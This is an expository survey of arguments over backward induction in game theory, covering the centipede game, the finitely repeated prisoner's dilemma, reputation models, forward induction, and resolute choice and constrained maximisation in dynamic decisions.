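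De Bruin argues that Aumann's defence combines the first interpretation with a principle of rationality that does not fit it. The three-move centipede suggests why. If Player 1's only choice is a plan made before the game, "stop, and I would stop later" is no better than "stop, and I would continue later", since both end the game at once. Substantive rationality nevertheless requires the first plan, as if Player 1 were going to face the last move as a separate decision.

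The economist Philip Reny argued in 1988 against deriving backward induction from common knowledge of rationality. In de Bruin's view, Reny treats game playing as extended in time, which allows players to learn from earlier moves, but then relies on implausible ways of revising beliefs. A defender of Aumann could accept the criticism of substantive rationality and rely instead on the 1998 theorem, which has a weaker premise, at least for the centipede. That premise is not enough for games like Stalnaker's, where the defender still has to say what a player should believe after an unexpected move.

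### Replacing common knowledge of rationality

The premise is easier to accept if it is limited to future choices. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, work in Aumann's framework but, like Selten, treat each decision as belonging to a separate agent. They show that players need to know only that others are rational at later histories. If Player 1 unexpectedly continues at the start of the centipede, Player 2 can then conclude that this choice was irrational without contradicting anything the condition requires Player 2 to know about Player 1's final choice. This answers the complaint that a deviation contradicts the premise, but not Binmore's point that a player who has just blundered may well blunder again.

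Andrés Perea's *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) replaces knowledge with belief, basing backward induction on common belief in future rationality. Catonini and Penta's *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (2024) proposes backwards rationalizability, a solution concept that applies the logic of backward induction to games in which players lack information about earlier moves or each other's payoffs. Asheim's *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction* (1999) considers only games of perfect information, but assumes players are certain that one another's preferences are consistent, rather than that their choices are rational.

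Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, do not assume that players know each other to be rational, but they study games written as tables rather than trees. They consider rules that assign each player a set of plausible actions in the whole table and in every smaller table made by deleting rows or columns. A player's plausible actions must all be best replies to a single belief about the opponent. They must also remain plausible when the players discard implausible ones, a condition the paper calls inheritance. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, these conditions leave exactly the actions that players use in the unique Nash equilibrium.

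The result does not settle the centipede game, because the game's table of plans contains ties. Player 2's two plans give the same payoffs if Player 1 stops at once. A rule can therefore satisfy both conditions while treating "stop at once" and "continue, then stop" as plausible for Player 1, and both plans as plausible for Player 2. Player 1's two plans are both best replies exactly when Player 1 believes that Player 2 continues with probability 1/3, as in Binmore's equilibrium.

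A more radical assumption is that a player knows nothing about the other's rationality. In Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, one player cautiously picks the move with the highest guaranteed payoff. In the three-move centipede, Player 1 is sure of 2 by stopping but only 1 by continuing, so a cautious Player 1 stops at once, as under backward induction. In the game that Pacuit and Roy use, stopping at the first move again guarantees 2 and continuing guarantees 1, so a cautious Player 1 stops there too, although backward induction leads to 3 for each player.

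The other player in Artemov and Prud'homme's model knows about this caution and can exploit it by truthfully revealing some of their own future moves. If Player 2 in the centipede commits to continuing and tells Player 1, Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 4 by continuing. Player 1 therefore continues, then stops at the last move, and Player 2 gets 2 instead of 0. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if the players alternate, have two options at each move and move *n* times each, *n* such disclosures are enough to bring about any outcome that disclosure can produce.

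## What may a player infer from an unexpected move?

In the three-move centipede, Player 2 has a choice only if Player 1 has just made a move that backward induction rules out. The standard solution requires Player 2 to assume that Player 1 will still follow backward induction at the last move. Player 2 might instead conclude that Player 1 will depart from it again.

### The backward induction paradox

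Suppose Player 2 has seen Player 1 continue. As in Binmore's example, Player 2 does at least as well by continuing as by stopping if they now believe Player 1 will continue again at the last move with probability 1/3 or more. Player 1 does at least as well by continuing at the start if Player 2 will continue with probability 1/3 or more. So leaving the backward-induction path can be reasonable because the other player would take it as a sign of more departures. This is the backward induction paradox, which Asheim and Brunnschweiler trace to work by Philip Reny and Kaushik Basu in the 1980s.

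A rational Player 1 can also benefit from continuing, because if Player 2 continues too, Player 1 can then stop and get 4, the highest payoff available. But Player 2 can work this out. If a rational Player 1 would continue in order to look irrational, continuing is only weak evidence of irrationality, and *x* may fall below 1/3. The paradox therefore undermines the argument that players must stay on the path, without proving that they will leave it.

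The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden applied the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1989. They argued that a player might cooperate to signal a willingness to cooperate later, so that both play tit for tat for a while. With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the current round, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2 in the next. The signal therefore increases the player's expected total over the two rounds if it raises the chance of that cooperation by more than 1/2. Neither player has to expect cooperation in the last round.

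### One player or two

The paradox depends on the same person moving twice. Asheim and Brunnschweiler, who credit Martin Dufwenberg and Matt Van Essen with this observation, compare the centipede with a three-player version in which Player 1 makes only the first move and a new Player 3 makes the last one. Player 3 gets the same payoff as Player 1 at every end point, so backward induction gives the same moves as before. But after an unexpected first move, Player 1 now never moves again.

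Asheim and Brunnschweiler look for a method of eliminating strategies that treats these two games differently. Their players are cautious: they may be certain of what the others will do, but they never treat any combination of strategies as impossible. Each player has a ranked list of probability distributions over the others' strategies. The first distribution is what the player expects. The player turns to the next one when the first leaves two strategies tied, or when something happens that the first assigned zero probability.

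The beliefs must also treat different opponents' strategies as statistically independent. They do so if one can merge the list into a single distribution in which the probability of each combination of strategies is the product of the probabilities of the separate strategies. Some probabilities in this distribution are infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

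The procedure first removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any cautious, independent belief. It then repeats the test, but each player's first distribution may now give positive probability only to the remaining strategies. The lower distributions must still cover all the original strategies. The procedure ends when a round removes nothing.

In the three-player version, it works as follows:

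1. Player 3 would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, and a cautious Player 3 does not rule out having to choose. The procedure removes "continue" for Player 3 and nothing else.
2. Player 2 now gives only an infinitesimal probability *η* to Player 3's continuing. Suppose Player 2 also gives an infinitesimal probability *ε* to Player 1's continuing. By independence, the probability of both is *εη*. If Player 1 does continue, the chance that Player 3 will too is *εη*/*ε* = *η*, the same as before. Continuing is therefore worth barely more than 2 to Player 2, and stopping is worth 3. The procedure removes "continue" for Player 2.
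3. Player 1 expects Player 2 to stop, so continuing is worth about 1 and stopping is worth 2. Only the backward-induction strategies remain.

In the original game, the first round removes Player 1's plan to continue twice, and the procedure then stops. Suppose Player 2's first distribution makes it certain that Player 1 will stop at once, and the second gives probability 1/3 to each of Player 1's three plans. If Player 1 continues, this contradicts the first distribution, so Player 2 uses the second. The two remaining plans are then equally likely, so continuing is worth (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 to Player 2, while stopping is worth 3. Independence does not prevent this, because Player 2 has one opponent. Player 1 may therefore expect Player 2 to continue, so the plan "continue, then stop" also survives. The game can end at any of the three moves, although Player 1 will not continue at the last.

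Asheim and Brunnschweiler's procedure refines an older one by Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg, which does not require independence. The older procedure stops after one round in both versions of the centipede, because Player 2 may take Player 1's move as evidence about Player 3.

The new procedure leaves only the backward-induction strategies in every game of perfect information in which each player chooses once and no player's own choice leads to a tie. It keeps exactly the strategies that players can choose when they commonly believe that everyone is rational and cautious and has independent beliefs. In the published version (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2023), Asheim and Brunnschweiler extend the result to players who choose only once on each path. This covers Hume's second farmer, who has one decision to make after being helped and another after being refused help, but never faces both.

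Backward induction thus still works under independence between players when nobody moves twice on the same path. But independence does not limit what a player's early moves can reveal about that player's later ones, which is the only kind of inference available in the two-player centipede and the repeated dilemma.

### When is one person's move evidence about another's?

The idea behind the three-player result is older than Asheim and Brunnschweiler suggest. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999), in *Interactive beliefs, epistemic independence and strong rationalizability*, assume that players revise their beliefs about an opponent only when they learn something about that opponent. In one of their examples, three players move in turn:

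| Who stops | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Player 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Nobody | 0, 2, 0 |

Player 1 and Player 3 would each lose by continuing. If Player 1 continues anyway, Player 2 might suspect that Player 3 is acting as Player 1's agent and will also continue. Player 2 should continue if they assign this a probability above 1/2. Under epistemic independence between opponents, Player 1's move does not change Player 2's belief about Player 3, so Player 2 still expects Player 3 to stop, and therefore stops.

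Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that this kind of independence gives the backward-induction strategies in perfect-information games without ties if no player moves twice on a path. The result requires only that the players are rational and have independent beliefs, and that both facts are commonly certain at the start of the game. In the original centipede, the same assumptions let Player 2 believe anything about the last move after an unexpected move, so Player 2 may continue. Asheim and Brunnschweiler write that no earlier non-equilibrium concept of this kind had both properties, but this one appears to.

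Elchanan Ben-Porath studied the case without independence in 1997. He assumed common certainty of rationality at the start of play and found that, in perfect-information games without ties, this leaves the strategies that survive Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure. Players in the centipede game may then continue past the first move. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem for that game, because the theorem requires knowledge, not just belief. Asheim showed that backward induction follows if the belief in rationality must hold in every subgame.

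Battigalli and Siniscalchi took the term "epistemic independence" from Stalnaker's *Belief revision in games* (1998). In his earlier paper on counterfactual reasoning, Stalnaker warned against confusing causes with evidence. The rules of a game may ensure that Player 1 cannot influence Player 3, but Player 2 can still learn something about Player 3 from Player 1's choice.

Even when nobody doubts that players choose separately, it is a further assumption that they are epistemically independent, meaning that one player's move is not evidence about what another will do. Suppose that in the three-player centipede, Player 1 and Player 3 may have learned the rules from the same faulty handout. When Player 1 continues, Player 2 thinks a misprint and an isolated slip are equally likely explanations. If a misprint would make Player 3 continue too, Player 2 assigns a probability of 1/2 to Player 3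 continuing, which is high enough to make continuing Player 2's better move.

### A small chance of tit for tat

In 1982, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson published a model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which early moves give information about later ones. Player 1 is either committed to tit for tat or rational with the usual payoffs, and Player 2 considers both possible from the start. Player 2 can therefore learn from cooperation by the ordinary rules of probability, without a new theory of surprises.

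A game of three rounds is enough to see how this works if the probability of commitment is as high as 0.6. Working backwards:

- In round three, a rational player defects. A committed Player 1 copies Player 2's move from round two.
- In round two, after mutual cooperation, a rational Player 1 defects. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 2 gets 2 + 3 over the last two rounds against a committed player and 0 + 1 against a rational one, an average of 3.4. Defecting brings an average of 3.2, so Player 2 cooperates.
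- In round one, a rational Player 1 who cooperates gets 2, then 3 by exploiting Player 2, and then 1, for a total of 6. Defecting at once would reveal that Player 1 is not committed and bring 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Player 2 also gains by cooperating, with an average total of 5.4 instead of 5.2.

A rational Player 1 therefore imitates tit for tat in the first round. Player 2 knows this may be an imitation but still finds cooperation worthwhile.

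In longer games, a much smaller chance is enough. Let *δ* be the initial probability that Player 1 is committed. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that depends on *δ* but not on the length of the game. We can derive a rough bound for the payoffs used here by comparing what a rational Player 1 can get by continuing to imitate a committed player with what it can get by stopping. Suppose *n* rounds remain, Player 1 has followed tit for tat so far, and Player 2 has just cooperated.

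1. If Player 1 now defects, Player 2 knows that Player 1 is not committed, and both defect from then on. Player 1 gets at most 3 + (*n* − 1) = *n* + 2.
2. Player 2 could cooperate until Player 1 defects and then defect for good. This would bring 2*n* against a committed player and at least *n* − 1 against a rational one. Player 2's actual plan must do at least as well, so it is worth at least *n* − 1 + *δ*(*n* + 1).
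3. Once a rational Player 1 drops the imitation, Player 2 gets only 1 in each later round. As a result, no plan can earn Player 2 more than 3 extra against a rational Player 1 compared with a committed one. Player 2's plan must therefore earn at least *n* − 4 + *δ*(*n* + 4) against tit for tat.
4. A player who follows tit for tat never finishes more than 3 behind the other. By imitating it to the end, Player 1 gets at least *n* − 7 + *δ*(*n* + 4). This is more than *n* + 2 if *δ*(*n* + 4) is above 9.

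A rational Player 1 therefore follows tit for tat until at most about 9/*δ* rounds remain. (If Player 2 has just defected, a similar calculation gives a weaker condition.) Before that point, repeated defection gives Player 2 a net loss that only better treatment near the end could make up. The gain from better treatment is limited, and adding up the worst cases gives at most 27/*δ* + 2 rounds with a defection in the whole game. If *δ* is 0.1, this bound is 272 rounds, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million.

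In the same year, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, used reputation to explain deterrence in Selten's chain-store game. Suppose there is a small chance that the store is tough and always fights. In the last town, an ordinary store accepts entry, so the competitor stays out only if the chance of a tough store is at least 1/2. In the town before that, an ordinary store can fight just often enough that a fight raises this chance to 1/2. If the chance starts at 1/4, an ordinary store fights a third of the time, so the overall probability of a fight is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is enough to keep the competitor there out.

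Each additional town halves the chance of toughness needed to deter a competitor. With all 20 towns still to come, the first competitor stays out if the chance that the store is tough is above 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. A tiny doubt about the store can therefore deter the first competitor, which would enter on the backward-induction path.

The kind of doubt matters as well as its size. If Player 2 suspected that Player 1 would always cooperate, instead of playing tit for tat, Player 2 would defect in every round, and a rational Player 1 would gain nothing by imitating the cooperator. These models also change the players' initial beliefs, whereas the paradox arises even if the players start out certain that everyone is rational.

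### Treating the surprise as a mistake

Before the centipede game begins, Player 2 may believe both that Player 1 is rational and that Player 1 expects Player 2 to stop. Together, these beliefs imply that Player 1 will stop at once. If Player 1 continues, Player 2 must give up at least one of those beliefs. The paradox arises when Player 2 concludes that Player 1 is irrational and will remain so.

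In *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, Perea describes players who draw a more limited conclusion. Whatever has happened, they believe that the others will choose rationally from now on, that the others will always believe the same about their opponents, and so on. They accept that past moves may have been mistakes. In the centipede game, Player 2 therefore regards the first move as a mistake and still expects Player 1 to stop at the last move. So Player 2 stops, and Player 1, foreseeing this, stops at the start.

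Perea also gives an elimination procedure for this kind of belief. The analyst removes a strategy at a certain point, and at all earlier points, if it does worse there than some alternative no matter which of their remaining strategies the other players use. The procedure never leaves a player without a strategy, so players can always hold these beliefs, even after a move that backward induction excludes.

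In effect, Perea's players treat one person's earlier and later moves as epistemically independent. This is easier to accept after one surprise than after many. If both players have cooperated for 99 rounds of a 100-round dilemma, each must still expect the other to defect in the last. If each cooperative move is an independent slip with a probability of 1/100, the probability that one player would make 99 of them is one in 10¹⁹⁸. A player who had given even a one-in-a-billion chance that the other was a habitual cooperator would now find that explanation far more likely. Perea's condition rules out such an inference about future play, however long the run of cooperation.

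The condition also makes the timing of moves matter where it seems irrelevant. Perea compares two versions of a game with the same payoffs, in which neither player sees the other's move before choosing. If Player 1 chooses first, Player 2 may believe that Player 1 has already chosen badly, and two moves are reasonable for Player 2. If they choose at the same time, Player 2 must believe that Player 1 is choosing rationally, and only one of those moves is reasonable.

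### Treating the surprise as deliberate

Player 2 can also keep believing that Player 1 is rational and give up the belief that Player 1 expected Player 2 to stop. Inferring a player's plans from a past move is called forward induction. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) formalises it using strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and remain certain until the evidence contradicts it.

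In the three-move centipede, a rational Player 1 might continue at the start because they think Player 2 is likely to continue too. Such a player would stop at the last move and take 4. Player 2 expects this and so stops at the second move. Perea's Player 2 also stops, but attributes Player 1's first move to carelessness rather than to a misjudgment of Player 2.

Longer games require an assumption about how much reasoning to attribute to a player who makes a surprising move. Battigalli and Siniscalchi assume that players always choose the most sophisticated explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate this with a four-move centipede game in which Player 1 moves first and third. Stopping at the first, second, third and fourth moves gives payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4) respectively, and continuing at the fourth gives (5, 3).

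1. A rational Player 2 stops at the last move, for 4 instead of 3.
2. A Player 1 who believes that Player 2 is rational stops at the third move, for 3 instead of 2.
3. A Player 2 who expects this stops at the second move, for 2 instead of 1.
4. A Player 1 who follows the argument this far stops at the first move, for 1 instead of 0.

If Player 1 continues at the first move, Player 2 can no longer believe that Player 1 has followed the whole backward induction argument. But Player 2 can still believe that Player 1 is rational and knows that Player 2 will stop at the last move. Player 2 therefore expects Player 1 to stop at the third move, so Player 2 stops at the second.

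Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that this reasoning leads to the backward-induction outcome in any finite game of perfect information in which no player gets the same payoff at two end points. A limited number of steps is enough. The players' plans can still differ from backward induction at histories that do not occur.

A game that they take from Reny shows the difference. The players again move in turn, with these payoffs:

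| Move | Who chooses | Payoffs from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 3, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0, 3 |

If Player 2 continues at the fourth move, the payoffs are (4, 0). Under backward induction, both players plan to stop at every move. Player 2 stops at the second move because Player 1 would otherwise stop at the third, which would give Player 2 a payoff of only 1.

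But a rational Player 1 would never continue at the first move in order to stop at the third, because that brings at most 2, and stopping at once would have brought 3. The only rational reason to continue is the hope of getting 4. Player 1 would have to believe, with a probability of at least 2/3, that Player 2 will continue at both moves, even though Player 2 would lose 3 by continuing at the last one. A Player 2 who explains the first move in this way expects Player 1 to continue again, and therefore plans to continue at the second move and stop at the fourth, for 3.

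Player 1 can foresee this plan, under which continuing would bring Player 1 at most 2, and so stops at the first move, as under backward induction. Perea's approach gives the same path for a different reason, because in it Player 2 would stop immediately if Player 1 continued, whereas in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's Player 2 would go on.

That theorem doesn't cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the players move simultaneously, but the same reasoning leads to constant defection there. A player who sees the other cooperate before the last round can explain it as an attempt to earn cooperation in return, without doubting that the other is rational. Both players therefore still expect defection in the last round. They then see no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the argument continues back to the first round.

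Forward induction can also rule out some subgame-perfect paths. Suppose Player 1 can end the game with payoffs of (2, 2) or enter a second stage in which both players choose a venue at the same time. They get (3, 1) if both choose Player 1's favourite, (1, 3) if both choose Player 2's, and nothing if they choose differently. On one subgame-perfect path, Player 1 ends the game immediately because Player 2 would choose their own favourite in the second stage. But a rational Player 1 would enter only in the hope of getting 3. If Player 2 recognises this, they will choose Player 1's favourite, so Player 1 enters.

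Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a game of this kind to show that the argument depends on which beliefs the players consider possible. If everyone takes it for granted that Player 1 expects Player 2 to insist, entering can only look irrational. Player 2 may then insist, and Player 1 should take (2, 2). Their theorem therefore uses a model that includes every belief a player could hold about the others' strategies and beliefs. They still describe their principle's assumptions about belief revision as "rather strong", and they do not present the principle as the correct account of rational belief.

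In a game with more than two players, a player who sees one opponent make a mistake must also decide whether to think less of the others. In their 1999 paper, Battigalli and Siniscalchi consider a game in which Player 1 makes an irrational opening move, after which Players 2 and 3 alternate moves. If Player 2 treats the opponents as a group, the mistake disproves the belief that all of them are rational, and Player 2 may then expect anything from Player 3. If Player 2 judges each opponent separately, Player 2 continues to believe that Player 3 is rational until Player 3's own moves show otherwise. Under this stricter assumption, the players again reach the backward-induction outcome in every perfect-information game without ties.

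*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) combines forward induction with caution, meaning that players never completely rule out any strategy. De Vito proves that the remaining strategies are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better.

In the table of plans for the three-move centipede, the first deletion removes Player 1's plan "continue, then continue". Against the two plans that remain, "continue" is weakly dominated for Player 2. If Player 1 stops at once, Player 2 gets 0 either way, and if Player 1 continues, Player 2 gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing. Once "continue" is deleted, Player 1 gets 2 by stopping at once and 1 by continuing, so Player 1 stops. Asheim and Brunnschweiler's procedure makes the same first deletion but keeps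 "continue" for Player 2, because even if Player 2 is certain that Player 1 will stop at once, Player 2 may believe anything about Player 1 if Player 1 continues instead.

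## Should a rational player judge the whole game or start from the last stage?

However players explain an unexpected move, they then choose by comparing the outcomes that are still possible. Nemoto and Gagen argue in the last part of their 2004 paper that players of unlimited rationality would instead consider the repeated dilemma as a whole, and would have no reason even to ask "what should we do if we are at the last stage?"

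### The last-stage argument

Defenders of backward induction usually begin by listing reasons to cooperate, such as building a reputation or avoiding punishment. None of these applies in the last round, because nothing comes after it. They conclude that the last round is simply a single prisoner's dilemma. Nemoto and Gagen's reply runs roughly as follows:

1. Backward induction can optimise only independent choices, so the analyst must first deal with any correlation between them.
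2. Common knowledge of rationality does not imply that the last round is independent of the earlier ones.
3. The lack of reputation effects, punishments and so on doesn't imply this either, because nobody has proved that only these effects can link the last move to earlier ones.
4. Players of unlimited rationality adopt correlated play whenever it pays more.
5. In the repeated dilemma it can pay more, with 2*N* for each player instead of *N*.
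6. Such players therefore choose for the game as a whole, and the usual argument fails to prove that constant defection is uniquely optimal.

Step 2 is true, since rationality alone does not determine which moves a player has. But the rules of the game do, and they let each player cooperate or defect in the last round after any history. The proof required in Step 3 is unnecessary. Defecting in the last round gains 1 whatever the other player does, so the analyst does not have to list every possible reason for cooperating and rule each one out. The gain disappears only if functional or counterfactual independence fails.

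The argument depends mainly on step 4, which treats correlated play as something that two players adopt together and cannot later abandon. But each player chooses only their own strategy. Suppose Player 2 will cooperate until Player 1 defects. Player 1 gets 2*N* by planning to cooperate throughout and 2*N* + 1 by planning to defect only in round *N*. A player who compares complete plans before the game starts, without considering the last stage separately, will still prefer the second. The two plans differ only in round *N*, so comparing them settles whether to defect in the last round, a question that Nemoto and Gagen think players should not ask.

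The question arises in actual play of the repeated dilemma, because round *N* takes place whatever the players do, whereas the last move of the centipede may never occur. If the players follow a plan of full cooperation, they can even predict the exact history that will precede round *N*.

Nemoto and Gagen also describe standard players as employing "myopic agents", who each choose at a single history. But a player who works backwards considers the whole future at every move. The player leaves out the total already earned, which no remaining move can change.

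### Each remaining part as a game of its own

Selten's case for starting from the last stage does not require players to be short-sighted. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, summarise his idea using self-enforcing forecasts, which give no player a reason to depart from the forecast play. A self-enforcing forecast for the whole game must agree with a self-enforcing forecast for what remains at any later point. Hillas and Kohlberg call this a multi-person version of Bellman's principle.

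Selten and John Harsanyi later made a stronger demand in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which proposes criteria for selecting one equilibrium as the solution of any game in which players cannot make binding agreements. One criterion is subgame consistency, which requires a subgame to have the same solution it would have as a separate game, regardless of what happened before it.

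The dilemma with the extra action E shows how much subgame consistency adds to subgame perfection. The threat of choosing E in the last round supported 99 rounds of cooperation on a subgame-perfect path. But apart from the totals already earned, the last round is the same game after every history, so subgame consistency requires the same solution each time. This rules out the threat, and without it the players cannot sustain cooperation in any round. Each player can then get at most 100 over 100 rounds, instead of 199.

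Hillas and Kohlberg reject the insistence on subgame consistency. One reason to doubt this requirement is forward induction, in which players draw conclusions from how they reached a subgame. Two subgames with identical moves and payoffs might then reasonably have different solutions.

This dispute does not affect the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because its last round has only one equilibrium. Someone who rejects subgame consistency can still accept that both players will defect in that round.

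### Separability for one person

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen used the name separability for the corresponding principle for a single person, which is that at each point they should choose as they would if the problem began there. The economist Peter Hammond defended a similar requirement as part of what he called consequentialism, the view that only the possible consequences of a choice should determine it. In 1988 he proved that, given a further assumption about continuity, anyone who satisfies his conditions in every finite decision tree must maximise expected utility.

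People who do not maximise expected utility can prefer one choice when they judge the whole game and another when they judge only the last stage. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they can take $3,000 or gamble on an 80% chance of $4,000.

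Before the first stage, a plan to gamble gives a 20% chance of $4,000, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and a plan to take the money gives a 25% chance of $3,000. The person prefers the plan to gamble. But if they reach the second stage, they prefer the certain $3,000.

McClennen identified three principles that such a person cannot satisfy together: ranking plans by their overall prospects, carrying out the plan one has adopted, and choosing at each point as if the problem began there (separability). A naive chooser adopts the plan to gamble and then abandons it. A sophisticated chooser predicts this change of mind and ranks only the plans they will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan to gamble and keeps to it, and so gives up separability.

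Preferences that depend on missed opportunities create a similar conflict. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) considers someone who searches boxes for a prize and wants to limit the greatest regret they might feel. They may plan at first to search every box, but after each empty one they reconsider the problem with only the remaining boxes and may give up. A sophisticated searcher who foresees this may start searching with a higher probability than someone who could commit to a full plan, to preserve the chance of finding the prize later. If there are enough boxes, however, the sophisticated searcher never starts.

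The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), which Chrisoula Andreou revised in 2025, discusses a harder case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each delivering a slightly stronger electric current than the last. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. Yet he would rather have stayed at 0 than end up in agony at 1,000.

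If he considers only one step at a time, he goes all the way to 1,000. Foresight prevents this but can lead to a strange result. Suppose, for simplicity, that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are less than 100 apart and the lower one otherwise. Working backwards, he would go on from any setting between 901 and 999 and end at 1,000. He would therefore stop at 900. By the same reasoning he would stop at 800, 700 and so on down to 0, so he refuses the first $10,000. If the device had 50 more settings at the top, he would stop at 50 instead and collect $500,000, even though he would stop far below the added settings.

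A resolute man could plan to stop at setting 99, collect $990,000 and keep to the plan, even though he would prefer setting 100 when the time came. Andreou argues in a 2023 book that a person can judge some outcomes acceptable and others unacceptable even when their preferences form a loop. Such judgments could give the man a reason to stop, which his preference between neighbouring settings does not.

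But these cases do not carry over directly to the repeated dilemma, where the players maximise expected payoffs and their preferences do not change or form loops. For a fixed forecast of the other player's strategy, the best plan includes defecting in round *N*, so a player who resolutely keeps to it will defect. Resolute choice can support full cooperation only if adopting a cooperative plan affects what the other player does.

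### The tree or the table

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made a different case for judging the game as a whole. They argued that a solution should depend only on the strategic form, the table of complete plans and their payoffs. If two game trees have the same table apart from duplicate rows or columns, they give the players the same incentives, so the order of moves should not matter in itself.

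Subgame perfection fails this test. Consider these payoffs, which Hillas and Kohlberg use in a related example, with the moves renamed:

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 enters and chooses A** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 enters and chooses B** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose first that Player 1 picks one of the three options in a single move and that Player 2, after entry, chooses without knowing whether Player 1 chose A or B. Staying out is then subgame-perfect if Player 2 plans to choose right. The only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection does not separately require that plan to be optimal after entry.

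If Player 1 instead decides first whether to enter and only then chooses between A and B, entry begins a subgame in which A is better than B whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 therefore chooses left, and Player 1 enters to get 4. Splitting one choice into two eliminates a subgame-perfect path, although the payoff table is the same except for a duplicate row for staying out.

Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution to satisfy backward induction in every game tree with the same payoff table. In this example, that requirement excludes staying out, even in the tree where Player 1 makes only one choice.

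Another of their examples shows a difficulty in combining the two requirements. Player 1 can take 1 from Player 2 at once or go on to a matching game, in which one of them wins 2 from the other. In the matching game, Player 2 chooses left with probability 1/2. Player 1 is then given a third option in that game, a lottery that brings 1 half the time and otherwise counts as one of the two existing moves. This option adds nothing to the game as a whole, because Player 1 could already have randomised between taking 1 at the start and going on to play that move. Yet backward induction now requires Player 2 to choose left with probability 5/12.

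In both versions Player 1 takes 1 at the start, so only the plan for a history that is never reached has changed. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore allowed a solution to be a set of equilibria instead of a single one. Here the set contains every plan in which Player 2 chooses left with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and all of these plans lead to the same path.

Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, derive this approach from explicit axioms. Every solution must contain an equilibrium that satisfies a strict form of backward induction, and solutions must not change when the analyst adds strategies or players that are irrelevant to the original players' choices. They interpret the second requirement as ruling out framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same problem when it is presented differently. They prove that in almost all finite games with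 perfect recall, a theory that satisfies the axioms can select only outcomes that are stable in a sense Mertens defined. Each solution is a connected set of equilibria, all with the same outcome. Their earlier result of this kind covered only two-player games.

*Common Reasoning About Admissibility* (Bicchieri and Schulte, 1996) describes a procedure that starts with the whole tree and removes any choice, at any stage, that is certain to do worse than an alternative. It then repeats the test on what remains. A player can therefore reject a bad first move immediately, whereas ordinary backward induction gets to it last. In games of perfect information, the two procedures still leave the same strategies.

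The three-move centipede shows why the freedom to start anywhere may make little difference. At first, only Player 1's plan to continue at the last move is certain to do worse than an alternative. Player 2's choice and Player 1's first choice both depend on what happens later. The procedure therefore has to start at the end, as it does in the repeated dilemma, even though its rules do not require this.

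Bicchieri and Schulte also prove that a stricter test, which removes weakly dominated strategies, gives the same result whether players reason from the tree or from the table. In the entry game above, B is worse than A. Once B is removed, Player 2 does at least as well by choosing left, and Player 1 then enters and chooses A in both versions of the tree.

None of this supports cooperation in the repeated dilemma. Kohlberg and Mertens look for solutions among the Nash equilibria, and in that game every Nash equilibrium leads to constant defection.

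### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher David Gauthier goes further than Kohlberg and Mertens by dropping the requirement that each player's plan be a best reply to the other's. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he describes constrained maximisers, who are disposed to cooperate with one another and to maximise their own payoffs against everyone else. Two such players cooperate for all 100 rounds and get 200 each, while two ordinary maximisers get 100 each. Yet either constrained maximiser could have got 201 by defecting in the last round.

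In a passage that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Gauthier says that it can be rational to keep a commitment even when another action would be better at that point, if the person expects to do better by keeping it than they would have done without making any commitment. In the last round, this means comparing the total of 200 from keeping the commitment with the 100 from never having made it, so the possible 201 is irrelevant.

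The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who criticises this theory, lists the principles behind it. Rational choice aims to make one's life go as well as possible, and the right way to deliberate is whichever way achieves this. A person can rationally intend an action only if they can expect that doing it will be rational. On this view, a player who knows that defecting will be the only rational choice in round 100 cannot rationally intend to cooperate then.

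Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, isolates the problem. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, and the person can keep the money without drinking. By the afternoon they have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how they could have intended to. By Gauthier's test, drinking is rational, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

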